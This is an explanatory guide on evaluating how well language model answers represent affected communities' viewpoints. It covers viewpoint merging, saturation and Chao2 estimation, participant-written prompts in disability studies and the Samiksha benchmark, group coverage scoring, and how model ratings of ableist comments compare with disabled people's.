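|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | "No. If I complain about unpaid nights, he can send me home." | End the tie | Carers can't safely complain |
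| Ana | "And agencies would pay more if we could leave." | End the tie | Competition would raise pay |
| Ben | "End it. Nobody reports a boss who controls their visa." | End the tie | Carers can't safely complain |
| Chipo | "Keep it. My agency paid for my flight because it knew I'd stay." | Keep the tie | Employers would stop paying for travel |
| Dalisay | "The woman I look after has nobody else." | Unclear | A client may depend on one carer |
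| Emeka | "Ana's right." | End the tie | Unclear |

Next, the evaluator merges paraphrases. A useful test is whether each speaker would feel represented by an answer that gave the other's version. Ana's first remark and Ben's pass, since both speakers say that carers can't complain about an employer who controls their right to stay. Ana gives different reasons for the same position in her two remarks, so the evaluator keeps them separate.

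The wording of a merged entry can change what people said. In STELA, a women's group said that a chatbot should not make "too many assumptions" about the user. The researchers merged this with similar rules from two other communities into a rule against assuming any qualities the user has not stated. A participant who was happy with a few sensible guesses might not have accepted the merged rule. Soni and colleagues argue that discussion with participants is a better way to interpret such labels than automated clustering.

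Only Chipo wants to keep the tie, but that view stays on the list. If the evaluator believes that agencies would go on paying for flights anyway, they can add a note about the evidence instead of deleting the entry.

The evaluator then sends the draft back to the participants. Each person can correct the entries based on their own remarks, then reads the rest of the list and adds anything missing. Dalisay explains that carers should be free to leave but should give three months' notice, so that a client has time to get used to someone new. An evaluator who had guessed her view might have recorded her as supporting the tie. Emeka had agreed with Ana about pay.

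| Viewpoint | Raised by |
|---|---|
| End the tie, because carers who could lose their visa can't safely complain | Ana, Ben |
| End the tie, because employers would have to compete on pay | Ana, Emeka |
| End the tie but require three months' notice, because clients need time to adjust | Dalisay |
| Keep the tie, because employers pay for travel only if carers are likely to stay | Chipo |

Suppose the model's answer had said that critics of the tie fear exploitation, while supporters say it gives employers certainty. It would arguably cover the first and last viewpoints and score 2/4 = 0.5. Without Dalisay's correction, the list would have had three viewpoints, and the same answer would have scored 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

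When participants read the full list, they will often agree with viewpoints they hadn't thought of. The evaluator should record these agreements separately from the viewpoints participants raised themselves. Agreement helps to estimate how popular a view is, but the evaluator needs the unprompted viewpoints to estimate how many are still missing.

Corrections should happen in private, because everyone in a group of five knows who wanted to keep the tie, and a published list with names could reach an employer. STELA's participants identified themselves to the moderator and researchers by two letters, which is enough to link a person to their remarks.

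### When to stop

Researchers usually try to keep interviewing until they reach saturation, the point at which further participants add no new viewpoints, but many simply declare that they have reached it. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a rule that others can check. The researcher counts the themes in the first few interviews, typically four to six, then counts how many new ones the next two or three interviews add. If the new themes are no more than 5% of the original count, or zero under a stricter version, the researcher can stop. Otherwise, the researcher moves the window of two or three interviews along by one and checks again.

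Suppose the first six carers raise ten viewpoints and the next three add one more. The share of new information is 1/10, or 10%, so the interviews continue. If carers eight, nine and ten add nothing, the evaluator has met even the stricter threshold after ten interviews.

Stopping after three interviews in a row with no new viewpoints is an easy rule to apply, but it can end the interviews too early. If five viewpoints are still missing and each participant has an independent 5% chance of raising each one, there is about a 46% chance (0.95^15) that three participants in a row will raise none of them and the list will wrongly appear complete.

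Published figures can also make saturation look quicker than it is. Guest and colleagues describe an earlier study of 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa, in which the first 12 interviews contained 92% of the themes found in all 60. That figure leaves out any themes that further interviews might have added. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* points out that the participants were also fairly alike and the questions were narrow. Research across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40 interviews to find the themes the sites shared.

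Broad themes also run out sooner than specific ideas. *Big Meaning* (2025) found that the number of new themes in a collection of articles levelled off while more detailed codes kept appearing. Viewpoints are closer to the detailed codes. In the care workers' discussion, "exploitation" might be a single theme, but it could cover unpaid nights, confiscated passports and illegal recruitment fees, and each might support a different position on visas.

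### Estimating how many viewpoints are missing

Ecologists have a similar problem when they set traps in a forest and want to know how many species they failed to catch. One of their methods is an estimator called Chao2, which Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, explain in detail. For a list of viewpoints, each participant takes the place of a trap. Let *S* be the number of viewpoints found, *m* the number of participants, *f*₁ the number of viewpoints that exactly one person raised, and *f*₂ the number that exactly two people raised. The estimated total is

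$$\hat{S}=S+\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose 30 care workers raise 18 viewpoints, of which six came from one person each and four from two people each. The estimated total is 18 + (29/30) × 36/8 = 22.35, so about four viewpoints are missing.

The formula ignores popular viewpoints because, unlike rare ones, they contain almost no information about what the sample missed. Six viewpoints came from one person each, so the 30 participants contributed an average of 6/30 = 0.2 viewpoints each that nobody else raised. This is also roughly the number of new viewpoints to expect from the next participant.

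The counts can also be used to estimate how hard the rare viewpoints are to find. On average, a participant's chance of raising a viewpoint that only one person has mentioned is about 2*f*₂/((*m* − 1)*f*₁), which here is 8/174, or 4.6%. Viewpoints that nobody has mentioned should be at least as hard to find. If each had a 4.6% chance of being raised, there would need to be 0.2/0.046, or about 4.35, to produce 0.2 new viewpoints per person. If they are rarer, there must be more of them.

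Chao2 is therefore a minimum. The estimate is close to the truth if the missed viewpoints are all about as easy to find as those found once, and too low otherwise. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the closely related Chao1 estimator to music, points out that a minimum total makes the share already found a maximum. The 30 carers have raised at most about 80% of the viewpoints. The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few rare viewpoints to count. Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 42 viewpoints.

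If no viewpoint came from exactly two people, the formula would divide by zero. In that case, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2 replaces *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

The method can also help an evaluator decide whether to continue. In the example, finding one more new viewpoint should take about five more participants. At the $150 to $175 that KFF paid each focus group participant, this would cost $750 to $875 in payments alone. Reaching 90% of the estimated total number of viewpoints would take about 15 more people, and reaching 95% would take about 30.

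The calculation assumes that the evaluator has merged the viewpoints correctly. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that unmerged paraphrases inflate the number of items seen only once, and therefore the estimate of what remains unseen. If the evaluator fails to notice that two carers made the same point, one viewpoint raised by two people becomes two viewpoints raised by one person each, and the estimated total rises from 22 to 29. Wrongly merging two viewpoints that were each raised by one person lowers the total from 22 to between 18 and 19. An evaluator should have a second person code the transcript too, and report the estimates from both codings.

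Chao2 also assumes that the participants are a random sample and that each one contributes independently. Group discussion breaks the second assumption, because people repeat what they have just heard or stay silent when someone else has already made their point. The evaluator can avoid this by counting viewpoints from the written answers people gave before meeting, or can treat each session as one unit, which would give STELA a sample of eight.

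Guest and colleagues object to probability-based methods partly because purposive sampling breaks the assumption of randomness, but their own rule doesn't solve the problem. If all 30 carers belong to one campaign and repeat its eight arguments, every viewpoint will come from more than one person. Chao2 will give an estimate of zero missing viewpoints, and Guest and colleagues' saturation rule will be met. A better check is to recruit a few carers by a different route, such as a church or an online panel, and see whether they say anything new.

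## Letting participants question the model and write the test questions

People discussing an answer mostly give viewpoints on the question it addresses, however many take part. Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether a care worker's visa should tie them to one employer. Carers who read the answer will talk about pay, complaints and notice periods. A carer using a chatbot alone might ask, "My boss has my passport. If I report him, will they deport me?" Some carers would go to the police in that situation, while others would find a new sponsor before telling anyone. The evaluator's question probably wouldn't bring out either view.

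The choice of questions therefore matters as much as the choice of raters. In STELA, researchers chose the conversations that participants judged, but three other studies gave participants more control. In one, disabled people decided what to ask a chatbot next. In another, disabled participants wrote their own prompts from the start, and in the third, community members wrote the questions for a whole benchmark. None measured viewpoint coverage, but each found things that the researchers' questions would probably have missed.

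### Disabled people question a chatbot

For *I wouldn’t say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues ran 19 online focus groups in which 56 disabled adults talked to LaMDA, a Google chatbot of the time. Each participant received $450 for about three hours, partly because the chatbot might produce something distressing.

The researchers wrote six opening prompts, all beginning "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities". The person might be completing a task, doing their job or going on an adventure. They settled on the wording after many trials, because they wanted detailed answers about disability without trying to provoke offensive ones. Each group used three of the six prompts. A moderator typed the first, participants reacted, and then they decided together what to ask next. Some reworded the opening prompts, and groups with time left over wrote new ones. Afterwards,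 participants filled in a survey about another group's conversations.

Participants rarely called the answers offensive or toxic, but they recognised stereotypes they had met all their lives, in which disabled people are helpless and want someone to fix them. In one of the model's stories, a man in a wheelchair can't cross the street because there is no ramp, so a little girl carries him. In another, a man with no legs becomes a successful comedian and buys two new legs. A test for slurs would pass both stories. Participants also complained of "inspiration porn", stories that use disabled people to make others feel good, such as by praising them for everyday tasks.

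Some problems appeared only because participants could reply to the chatbot. The chatbot described a boy called Tom, who sat in his wheelchair and wished he could play basketball with his friends. When a participant asked why he couldn't, the chatbot said it was because he was in a wheelchair. Participants pointed out that wheelchair basketball is a well-known sport. When one group asked for a story about invisible disabilities, the chatbot told them about a girl with no arms or legs.

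In the survey, participants judged whether answers were toxic, hateful, insulting, misinformative or stereotypical. Most thought these terms were a good start, and participants suggested 33 more, including "dehumanizing", "assumptive" and "violation of autonomy". Gadiraju and colleagues turned the feedback into six questions for future raters, such as how accurately a statement represents people's lives and how much it violates a person's autonomy.

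The participants disagreed on some points. One excused the chatbot because "it's AI, you know?", while another thought it should do better than a human because it had learned from so many sources. Many preferred positive stories but accepted sad ones if they were realistic and did not blame the disability. Participants also acknowledged that a stereotype can be true of some people and still harm others.

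The analysis sometimes treated one person's view as fact. A participant objected when the chatbot treated wheelchairs as assistive technology, saying that a wheelchair is a mobility aid or even an "extension of self". The paper lists this usage under misinformation, although official definitions of assistive technology usually include wheelchairs. An evaluator compiling viewpoints should record the participant's objection but has no reason to mark the chatbot wrong.

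The study mapped possible harms and did not measure how common they were. Twenty of the 56 participants were blind, but only two were deaf and one was non-verbal. Some groups consisted entirely of deaf or blind people because of interpreters and captioning. This helped them discuss shared experiences but may have hidden disagreements between people with different disabilities. LaMDA is long out of date, so current models may not make the same mistakes.

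The main limit for viewpoint coverage is that every opening prompt asked for a story. A story about a man crossing the street doesn't have to represent anyone's position on disability benefits or assisted dying. A participant who wanted to know how the chatbot handled those subjects had to steer the conversation to them or hope for spare time at the end.

### Writing and editing image prompts

For *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) recruited 21 people with a range of disabilities, health conditions and access needs. Participants wrote their own prompts for an image generator instead of starting from supplied ones. They chose the topics, wrote in the language they preferred, and edited the prompts as they would in everyday use.

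*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who found that image generators kept showing the same few reductive types. Earlier research had already found stereotypes in such images, but the participants who wrote their own prompts found harms it had not discussed, in which disability intersected with race and class. A researcher's prompt could miss these harms. If it asks only for "a blind person", nobody can tell whether the image got race or class wrong. A participant who asks for someone like themselves can see what the generator changed.

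Participants also described how they were affected by images they had made themselves, which someone rating a stranger's images couldn't have reported. The participants' prompts gave the researchers categories of the terms people use for their own conditions, which later, larger tests can draw on.

Rewriting the prompts mostly failed to improve the images, although others had proposed better prompting as a remedy for misrepresentation. A test that scored only the first image could not have shown whether this remedy worked.

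Participants' own prompts can introduce stereotypes too. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that people wanted the subjects of their images to "look" disabled, which sometimes perpetuated stereotypes by accident. A migrant's question about immigration may also rest on a false belief about the law. An evaluator should keep the question, since other people are likely to ask it too, but should not assume its premise is correct.

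The method applies to text better than the findings do, because an image of a person has to show a particular body in a particular place, while a text answer can set out several positions with reasons. But the wording of the prompt matters in both. Someone who writes "assisted suicide" may get a different answer from someone who writes "assisted dying", so evaluators should keep participants' own wording.

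In text, the equivalent of editing a prompt is asking a follow-up question. Some of Gadiraju and colleagues' participants got better answers this way, but one said that needing three or four attempts felt like "you're doing the work". An evaluator could score coverage in the first answer and again after one follow-up. If a viewpoint appears only after the follow-up, a user who has never heard of it probably won't know to ask for it.

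### How Samiksha built a benchmark

Unlike a conversation with a chatbot, the Indian project Samiksha, whose name means careful analysis, produces a standard set of questions that can be put to later models. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that ran from June to August 2025 and tested answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three organisations ran it: Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, and Karya, which provides paid digital work to people in low-income communities.

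The researchers first interviewed representatives of five health organisations, four of which already used chatbots, about what people wanted to know and what good and bad answers looked like. They had planned for the organisations to supply sample questions with ideal answers, but the organisations were unpaid and had time for only a few hour-long conversations. The researchers used their notes to draw up eight themes, such as maternal health, chronic conditions and care for older people, plus a category for everything else.

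Karya then recruited five native speakers of each language to write questions. The 15 writers were 19 to 36 years old, and all used chatbots regularly. Eleven were women, and all but one had been to university. They each wrote about 50 questions, at 10 rupees a question, and could skip topics they didn't want to write about. Coordinators trained them, gave feedback and sent back questions that were too general or sounded like exam questions. The result was 810 questions, 270 in each language.

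One writer had heard from a friend that women who often wear jeans, especially at night, are less likely to have children, and asked if this was true. Another wrote that the older women at home say a mother should breastfeed immediately after birth, but hospital doctors prevent it, and asked what the family should do. A medical exam might cover the benefits of early breastfeeding, but it would be unlikely to ask whose advice to follow when older relatives and doctors disagree.

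The writers also adapted 260 questions from a real chatbot's logs into each language, but the researchers left these out of the evaluation because many depended on earlier messages or on local details that didn't translate.

Even so, the researchers influenced what people wrote. After they gave a question about snakebite as an example, several writers asked about rat bites. The writers also tended to ask for general information, while real users often have more urgent problems. Nobody over 36 wrote a question, so all the questions about caring for older people came from younger people. An 80-year-old might have asked how to stop her son from speaking to the doctor for her.

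Three models answered all 810 questions under the same instructions and word limit: Sarvam-M from the Indian company Sarvam AI, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Twenty-three native speakers, including 12 who had worked on the questions, rated the answers. They chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for whether each answer was clear, whether it was helpful and relevant, whether it seemed accurate, and whether it was complete without being too long. They recorded a spoken explanation for each rating. They also compared answers in pairs and picked the one they preferred, using whatever standards they liked.

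Hamna and colleagues chose not to write ideal answers to compare the models' answers with. Writing good medical answers takes experts a lot of time, and the researchers worried that a single approved answer would bring back the institutional biases they were trying to avoid.

The four criteria include only part of what the health organisations asked for. They wanted chatbots to start by asking for missing details, to be reassuring without being prescriptive, and to consider a user's family and social situation. None of these became a separate criterion, partly because the test allowed only one question and one answer. The organisations also disagreed. One favoured a reassuring answer even if it was slightly optimistic, and another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers decided how to turn this advice into a form that non-experts could fill in.

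Qwen3 received the highest average ratings, followed closely by Sarvam-M, with Llama last. People also preferred Qwen3 in the paired comparisons.

### Automated scores in the pilot

GPT-4o and Sarvam-M served as automated judges and rated the same answers. On average, they ranked the three models in much the same order as people did, but they gave almost every answer close to full marks.

The two automated judges agreed with people far less about individual answers. The correlation between the two judges' scores was about 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation between either judge and the human raters was only about 0.13, so an automated score accounted for less than 2% of the variation in human ratings. Agreement was lowest on helpfulness, at 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M. In the paired comparisons, GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's answers overall,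 while people and Sarvam-M itself preferred Qwen3's.

Hamna and colleagues conclude that automated judges can't replace people in a setting like this, but could do most of the ranking while people check the most important or risky cases. The results support this for the two judges tested, both of which are now old. They don't show that the human raters were right whenever they disagreed with the judges. A judge that gives nearly everything full marks will correlate weakly with any rater, and human ratings vary partly because people have different standards. The raters also said they found accuracy hard to assess.

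### From 810 questions to 23,785

*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes a much larger version, with 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English. The questions cover health, law, education and finance, and the researchers consulted 14 organisations. Seventeen models answered the questions, and people rated 14 of the models in about 150,000 assessments. The results came out in December 2025, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025*. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives somewhat different totals of more than 25,000 questions and six domains. It adds that experts checked a sample of the community's ratings and broadly agreed with them.

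After the pilot, the researchers stopped asking raters to judge accuracy. Raters instead said whether they would trust an answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to look at it. They also ticked specific faults, such as repetition or missing details. The researchers also added a criterion for how well the answer reflected the raters' local context, which was closer to what the health organisations had wanted.

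On a scale from 1 to 3, the 14 models averaged 2.57. Qwen3-235B-Instruct came first with 2.68 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last with about 2.43. But when people compared answers in pairs, Google's Gemma 3-27B came first and GPT-5 came second. Bhat and colleagues describe GPT-5's answers as wordy and full of jargon. Perhaps raters marked more faults in long answers but still preferred them to less detailed ones. A developer could truthfully use the same benchmark to advertise GPT-5 as nearly the best of the 14 models or to criticise it as the worst.

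The models differed more on local context than on any other criterion. Some answers to Bengali questions assumed that the user lived in Bangladesh. For example, one question about paying an electricity bill online got an answer about Bangladeshi payment apps. This was partly because the researchers had not told the models which country the questions came from, but a real user in Kolkata might not think to mention it either.

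The larger study also used four automated judges, whose scores again differed from people's. Adjusting the judges with human ratings made them more reliable, but they still had limitations across languages.

### Good answers can still leave viewpoints out

Samiksha measures the quality of an answer, not how many viewpoints it represents. One Tamil speaker asked what rights men and women have in marriage under Indian law, and why those rights differ by religion. Whether India should have a single marriage law for all religions is one of the country's most contested political questions. The raters complained about spelling mistakes, mixed scripts and awkward legal language. An answer without these faults could have received full marks even if it gave only the arguments for keeping the separate laws, or only those for replacing them.

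An example from the Collective Intelligence Project shows how an evaluator could adapt such a question. A woman tells a chatbot that her husband sometimes hits her, and that she wants to be safe but doesn't want to send him to jail. The chatbot cites a law and tells her how to complain to an official. The project suggests better replies, such as offering a confidential helpline or explaining that a court can, without jailing her husband, order him not to hurt her.

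To measure coverage, the evaluator would also need to ask women who had been in this situation what she should do and why. Some might tell her to leave at once. Others might want her to speak to a counsellor first, or fear that a court order would make him more violent. A reply can be kind, practical and locally accurate but include only one of these views.

### What participants' control costs

The table shows who made the main decisions in each study.

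| | LaMDA conversations | Image prompts | Samiksha pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Researchers at first, then participants | Participants | Researchers, using organisations' advice; writers chose within themes |
| Wording | Researchers at first, then participants | Participants | Community members, with training and feedback |
| Criteria | Researchers, with additions from participants | Participants, for their own images | Researchers, using organisations' advice |
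| Interpretation | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, using raters' explanations |
| Can someone repeat it with a new model? | Only the opening prompts | The prompts, but not the editing | Yes |

Researchers did the final interpretation in all three studies, but some projects give communities more control over the criteria. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, researchers spent three months with three disability organisations, building a tool that lets communities define good representation and assemble their own collections of images.

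A test is hard to repeat when participants choose their own follow-up questions. "Why can't Tom play basketball?" makes sense only if the model has already mentioned Tom. If participants ask each model different things, one model may score higher just because it got easier questions. Samiksha avoids this by letting people write freely and then asking every model the same questions.

Even when the questions are fixed, scores aren't comparable between languages, because each language has its own questions. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* warns for this reason that scores on its expert-written questions in Indian languages are not a direct comparison of language ability. The same caution applies to Samiksha, where models averaged 2.65 in Hindi and 2.61 in Indian English. The Hindi questions may have been easier, or the raters more generous.

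The same problem would arise if communities wrote their own questions. If disabled people's questions produce lower coverage than a general sample's questions, the models may represent disabled people badly, or disabled people may have asked about subjects on which there are more viewpoints to cover. An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by including some questions that both groups answer. Each community's own questions then add subjects that the shared questions leave out.

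Measuring coverage also takes more work when participants write the questions, because each question needs its own list of viewpoints. Collecting views from 30 people on each of the pilot's 810 questions would take 24,300 written statements. If each person answered three questions, as in OvertonBench, that would require 8,100 participants. An evaluator would have to choose a few questions, and could ask the community to pick the ones its members disagree about most.

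The evaluator could keep some of the benefit of conversation by adding a fixed follow-up that works after any answer, such as "What might someone in my position say against that?" The evaluator would then ask each model the same two questions.

Publishing the test questions lets other people check the results but also lets developers train models on those questions. Bhat and colleagues mostly tested models with open weights, partly to prevent their questions from leaking. An evaluator could publish half the questions and keep the rest private, then ask the community to write replacements when the law changes or the private questions leak.

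## Scoring answers against the affected group's viewpoints

Once an evaluator has chosen the questions, they can put them to a model and check each answer against the viewpoints the community supplied. Group coverage uses the ordinary coverage formula, with the group's list in place of the whole population's. If O_M is the set of viewpoints in the model's answer and O_g is the set that members of group g hold, then

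$$\text{group coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_g|}{|O_g|}$$

Each answer gets a separate score for each group, so a paragraph on assisted dying could cover most of the public's viewpoints but few of disabled people's. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring validity for each group too, but a low validity score is harder to interpret because an answer's validity for one group falls when it also represents other people's views.

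### Mentioned or fairly represented

An answer can mention a view without representing it fairly. Suppose a disabled woman opposes assisted dying because her council has cut her care hours, and she fears that people in her position would choose to die for lack of help. A model writes that "some disabled people have emotional concerns about pressure". Someone checking whether the answer mentions pressure would pass it, but the woman probably wouldn't accept it as her view.

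Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who created OvertonBench, first tried to detect viewpoints automatically by having a model judge whether one text implies another. This method failed on longer texts and on sentences that made several claims, so they asked people to rate the answers instead. They originally wanted to study which view an answer puts first, how much space it gives each view, and whether it presents one as fact and another as speculation. An answer can mention every view and still be unfair in any of these ways.

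The people who hold a view should rate the answers, because they know which parts of their reasoning an answer must include. Another member of the same community isn't an adequate substitute, because a migrant who wants open borders may not notice that an answer has caricatured the views of a migrant who wants stricter borders.

Raters who hold a viewpoint can be unfair too, and some will mark an answer down because it also presents their opponents' view well. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking separately whether the answer gives the rater's position and reason, and whether it does so fairly. Asking raters what is missing also gives developers something to fix.

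The evaluator then needs a rule for turning several ratings into a yes or no. OvertonBench requires a mean rating of at least 4 out of 5, although its formal definition requires only that most holders feel represented. These rules can give different results. If six people give ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, four of them feel at least mostly represented, but the mean is only 3.5.

If three holders of a viewpoint rate an answer 5 and three rate it 1, the evaluator may have merged two different viewpoints. The evaluator should ask them why they gave those ratings before recording a mean of 3.

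### A worked example

In this invented example, 36 migrants answer the question "Should asylum seekers be allowed to work while they wait for a decision?" They express six viewpoints, each held by six people. A model answers the same question, and each person rates how well the answer represents their view.

| Viewpoint | Mean rating | 95% interval | Covered at 4? | Covered at 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
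| Yes, because people could support themselves | 4.4 | 3.2–5 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, because employers need workers | 4.1 | 2.9–5 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, but only after six months, to discourage weak claims | 3.6 | 2.4–4.8 | No | Yes |
| Yes, because waiting with nothing to do makes people ill | 2.9 | 1.7–4.1 | No | No |
| No, because it would lower the wages of migrants already here | 4.0 | 2.8–5 | Yes | Yes |
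| Yes, but with any employer, because a tied worker can't complain | 2.2 | 1.0–3.4 | No | No |

Group coverage is 3/6 = 0.5 at a threshold of 4 and 4/6 ≈ 0.67 at a threshold of 3.5. The evaluator should therefore choose the threshold before seeing any ratings and also publish the result at a second threshold.

The intervals assume that ratings within each viewpoint have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For six people, the 95% interval extends on either side of the mean by

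$$2.57 \times \frac{1.1}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 1.15$$

where 2.57 is the multiplier from the *t* distribution for a sample of six. The calculation is approximate because ratings can't go above 5, and the table cuts the intervals off there.

Five of the six intervals include 4. Only the last viewpoint clearly falls short, and none clearly passes. The score of 0.5 is therefore compatible with an answer that adequately represents anywhere from zero to five of the six viewpoints.

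### What to report from small cells

Statisticians call each combination of group and viewpoint a cell. With six people per cell, an evaluator can report how many people rated the answer, their mean rating and its interval, and what they said was missing. In the example, the evaluator can also say that the answer failed the people worried about tied permits, but not that the model represents half of migrants' views or beats another model that scored 2/6.

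With 30 people in each cell, the interval would narrow to about 0.4 points either way, but this one question would need 180 participants. Even then, a viewpoint with a mean of 4.0 could fall on either side of the threshold.

Comparing two answers takes fewer people if the same people rate both, because a strict rater will be strict about both. Suppose the six people worried about tied permits rate a revised answer 0.9 points higher on average, and the standard deviation of their individual changes is 0.6. The 95% interval for the improvement is about 0.3 to 1.5 points. The revision clearly helped, but the evaluator still doesn't know exactly how well either answer represents the view.

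Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting cell sizes and uncertainty. They also suggest partial pooling, which makes estimates for small cells less noisy by pulling each mean towards the overall mean, as long as the evaluator states its assumptions. In the example, the overall mean is 3.53, and a standard version of the method moves each viewpoint's mean about 29% of the way towards it. The three highest means become 4.15, 3.94 and 3.86, so coverage drops from 3/6 to 1/6 at a threshold of 4 but stays at 4/6 at a threshold of 3.5.

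Partial pooling also raises the lowest mean from 2.2 to 2.6, which makes the worst failure look milder. It assumes that the answer represents the viewpoints similarly well. That assumption is questionable when the purpose is to find views that models handle unusually badly, so an evaluator who pools should publish the original means too.

Small groups also affect OvertonBench scores. On the question about diversity programmes, which had four viewpoints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25. Its weighted score was 0.017, equivalent to one participant in 60, so a single person's rating made the difference between a score of 0 and 0.25. On the question about firing government workers, the algorithm divided about 60 people into 19 viewpoint groups, or roughly three people per group.

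Very small groups also raise a privacy problem. If only two refused asylum seekers from one town hold a view, publishing their ratings and comments could identify them. The evaluator can publish the viewpoint without saying who held it.

### Disabled people's ratings compared with models'

Recruiting people from small groups is expensive, so an evaluator may want to use a language model instead. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2025), Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha tested how closely models' judgements match those of disabled people. They collected 200 comments, mainly from social media, of which 175 were ableist, meaning they demeaned or stereotyped disabled people, and 25 were not.

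Of the 190 raters recruited through Prolific, 130 were disabled and 60 were non-disabled. Each rated up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on a ten-point scale. Four language models rated every comment on both scales. Three toxicity classifiers, the programs that platforms use to flag abusive posts, scored toxicity only. The table shows the average scores for the ableist comments.

| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism |
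|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 4.03 | – |
| Microsoft's Azure classifier | 3.39 | – |
| Google's Perspective classifier | 3.34 | – |

The classifiers scored the comments three to four points lower than disabled people did. Part of this gap may come from the scales. Perspective, for example, estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how toxic it is. The language models' scores were much closer on average, but their ableism scores differed, with Gemini's well below disabled people's and Claude's about a point above.

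A model's average score can match a group's even when their scores for individual comments differ. GPT-4's toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with disabled people's scores, compared with 0.57 for OpenAI's much more lenient classifier. The comparison is rough because the classifier's figure may include the non-ableist comments, which are easier to tell apart.

The largest gaps concerned remarks that sound kind. Disabled people rated a comment calling autism a gift that "makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Models also rated some comments too harshly. Disabled people gave a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur 1.33 for ableism, but Claude gave it 6.6, apparently because it contained the word. Each comment received about six or seven ratings, so these averages are as uncertain as the cells in the invented example.

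Another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations for their scores. They appreciated that the models recognised common insults and explained them briefly, but found many explanations vague, clinical or condescending. One comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude judged the comment correctly, saying it treated disabilities as "mutually exclusive or monolithic", but left out the facts that made it wrong. A disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some sight, and that migraines don't depend on vision alone.

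Some explanations were too harsh. When a commenter prayed for God to take away someone's wheelchair, Gemini called the remark "extremely malicious". A disabled participant thought that people who say such things may not realise that some conditions are permanent. An automated judge that interprets such remarks as Gemini did might approve an answer that attributes malice to people whom the community would rather educate.

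### What changed with later models

All the models in that study are now old, and later results differ. *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) tested newer versions of three of them on 100 of the same comments. Gemini, which had scored ableism 1.7 points below disabled Americans, now scored it 2.9 points above them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also about two points above. The second study used fewer comments and a scale starting at 0, so the gap sizes aren't strictly comparable, but these differences probably don't explain a reversal as large as Gemini's. An evaluator who raised the newer Gemini's scores to correct for the older version's low ones would have moved them further from disabled Americans' ratings.

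Disabled people don't always prefer other disabled people's explanations. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist phrases in short stories, explain the problem and suggest a correction. The researchers combined these notes into one set for each story and had GPT-4o produce its own set. More than 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing that both came from AI. They agreed with each set about 72% of the time, but 44% preferred GPT-4o's notes overall and 23% preferred the human ones.

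Participants liked GPT-4o's clear and consistent style, and valued the emotional depth of the human notes. The procedure had probably removed some of that depth, because the researchers had told the human annotators to write objectively, like a spell checker, and to leave out personal stories. GPT-4o also drafted summaries of the human notes, which the researchers edited to restore the original wording. The study therefore compared GPT-4o with a merged and toned-down version of disabled people's views. It suggests that models can write explanations disabled people like, but not that a model can predict how a particular disabled person would rate an answer.

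### How much a rater's identity explains

Evidence suggests that group membership does not largely determine ratings, so a few members cannot be assumed to speak for the rest. In the first ableism study, disabled people rated ableist comments about one point higher on average than non-disabled people, but individual ratings typically differed from their group's average by about two points. On these figures, whether a rater is disabled would explain no more than about 4% of the variation in ratings.

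Poole-Dayan and colleagues' pilot study found that demographic details also predicted individual ratings poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted how well people would feel represented by an answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its average error was 1.38 points when given only a person's age, sex, ethnicity and politics, 1.05 when given only their written view, and 0.59 when given their ratings of other answers to the same question. The test used only 250 ratings and didn't include disability or migration status, which might predict ratings better on questions about those topics.

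Members of a group can also disagree strongly among themselves. Smith and colleagues measured agreement between annotators who shared a type of disability, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.18 for people with reduced mobility to 0.40 for people with intellectual or learning disabilities.

An average can hide large differences on particular items. Phutane and Vashistha compared ableism ratings from disabled people in the United States and India. The two groups' averages differed by only half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, because large gaps in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

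| Comment | Disabled Americans | Disabled Indians |
|---|---|---|
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 5.28 | 1.63 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 0.67 | 8.13 |
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.11 | 9.56 |

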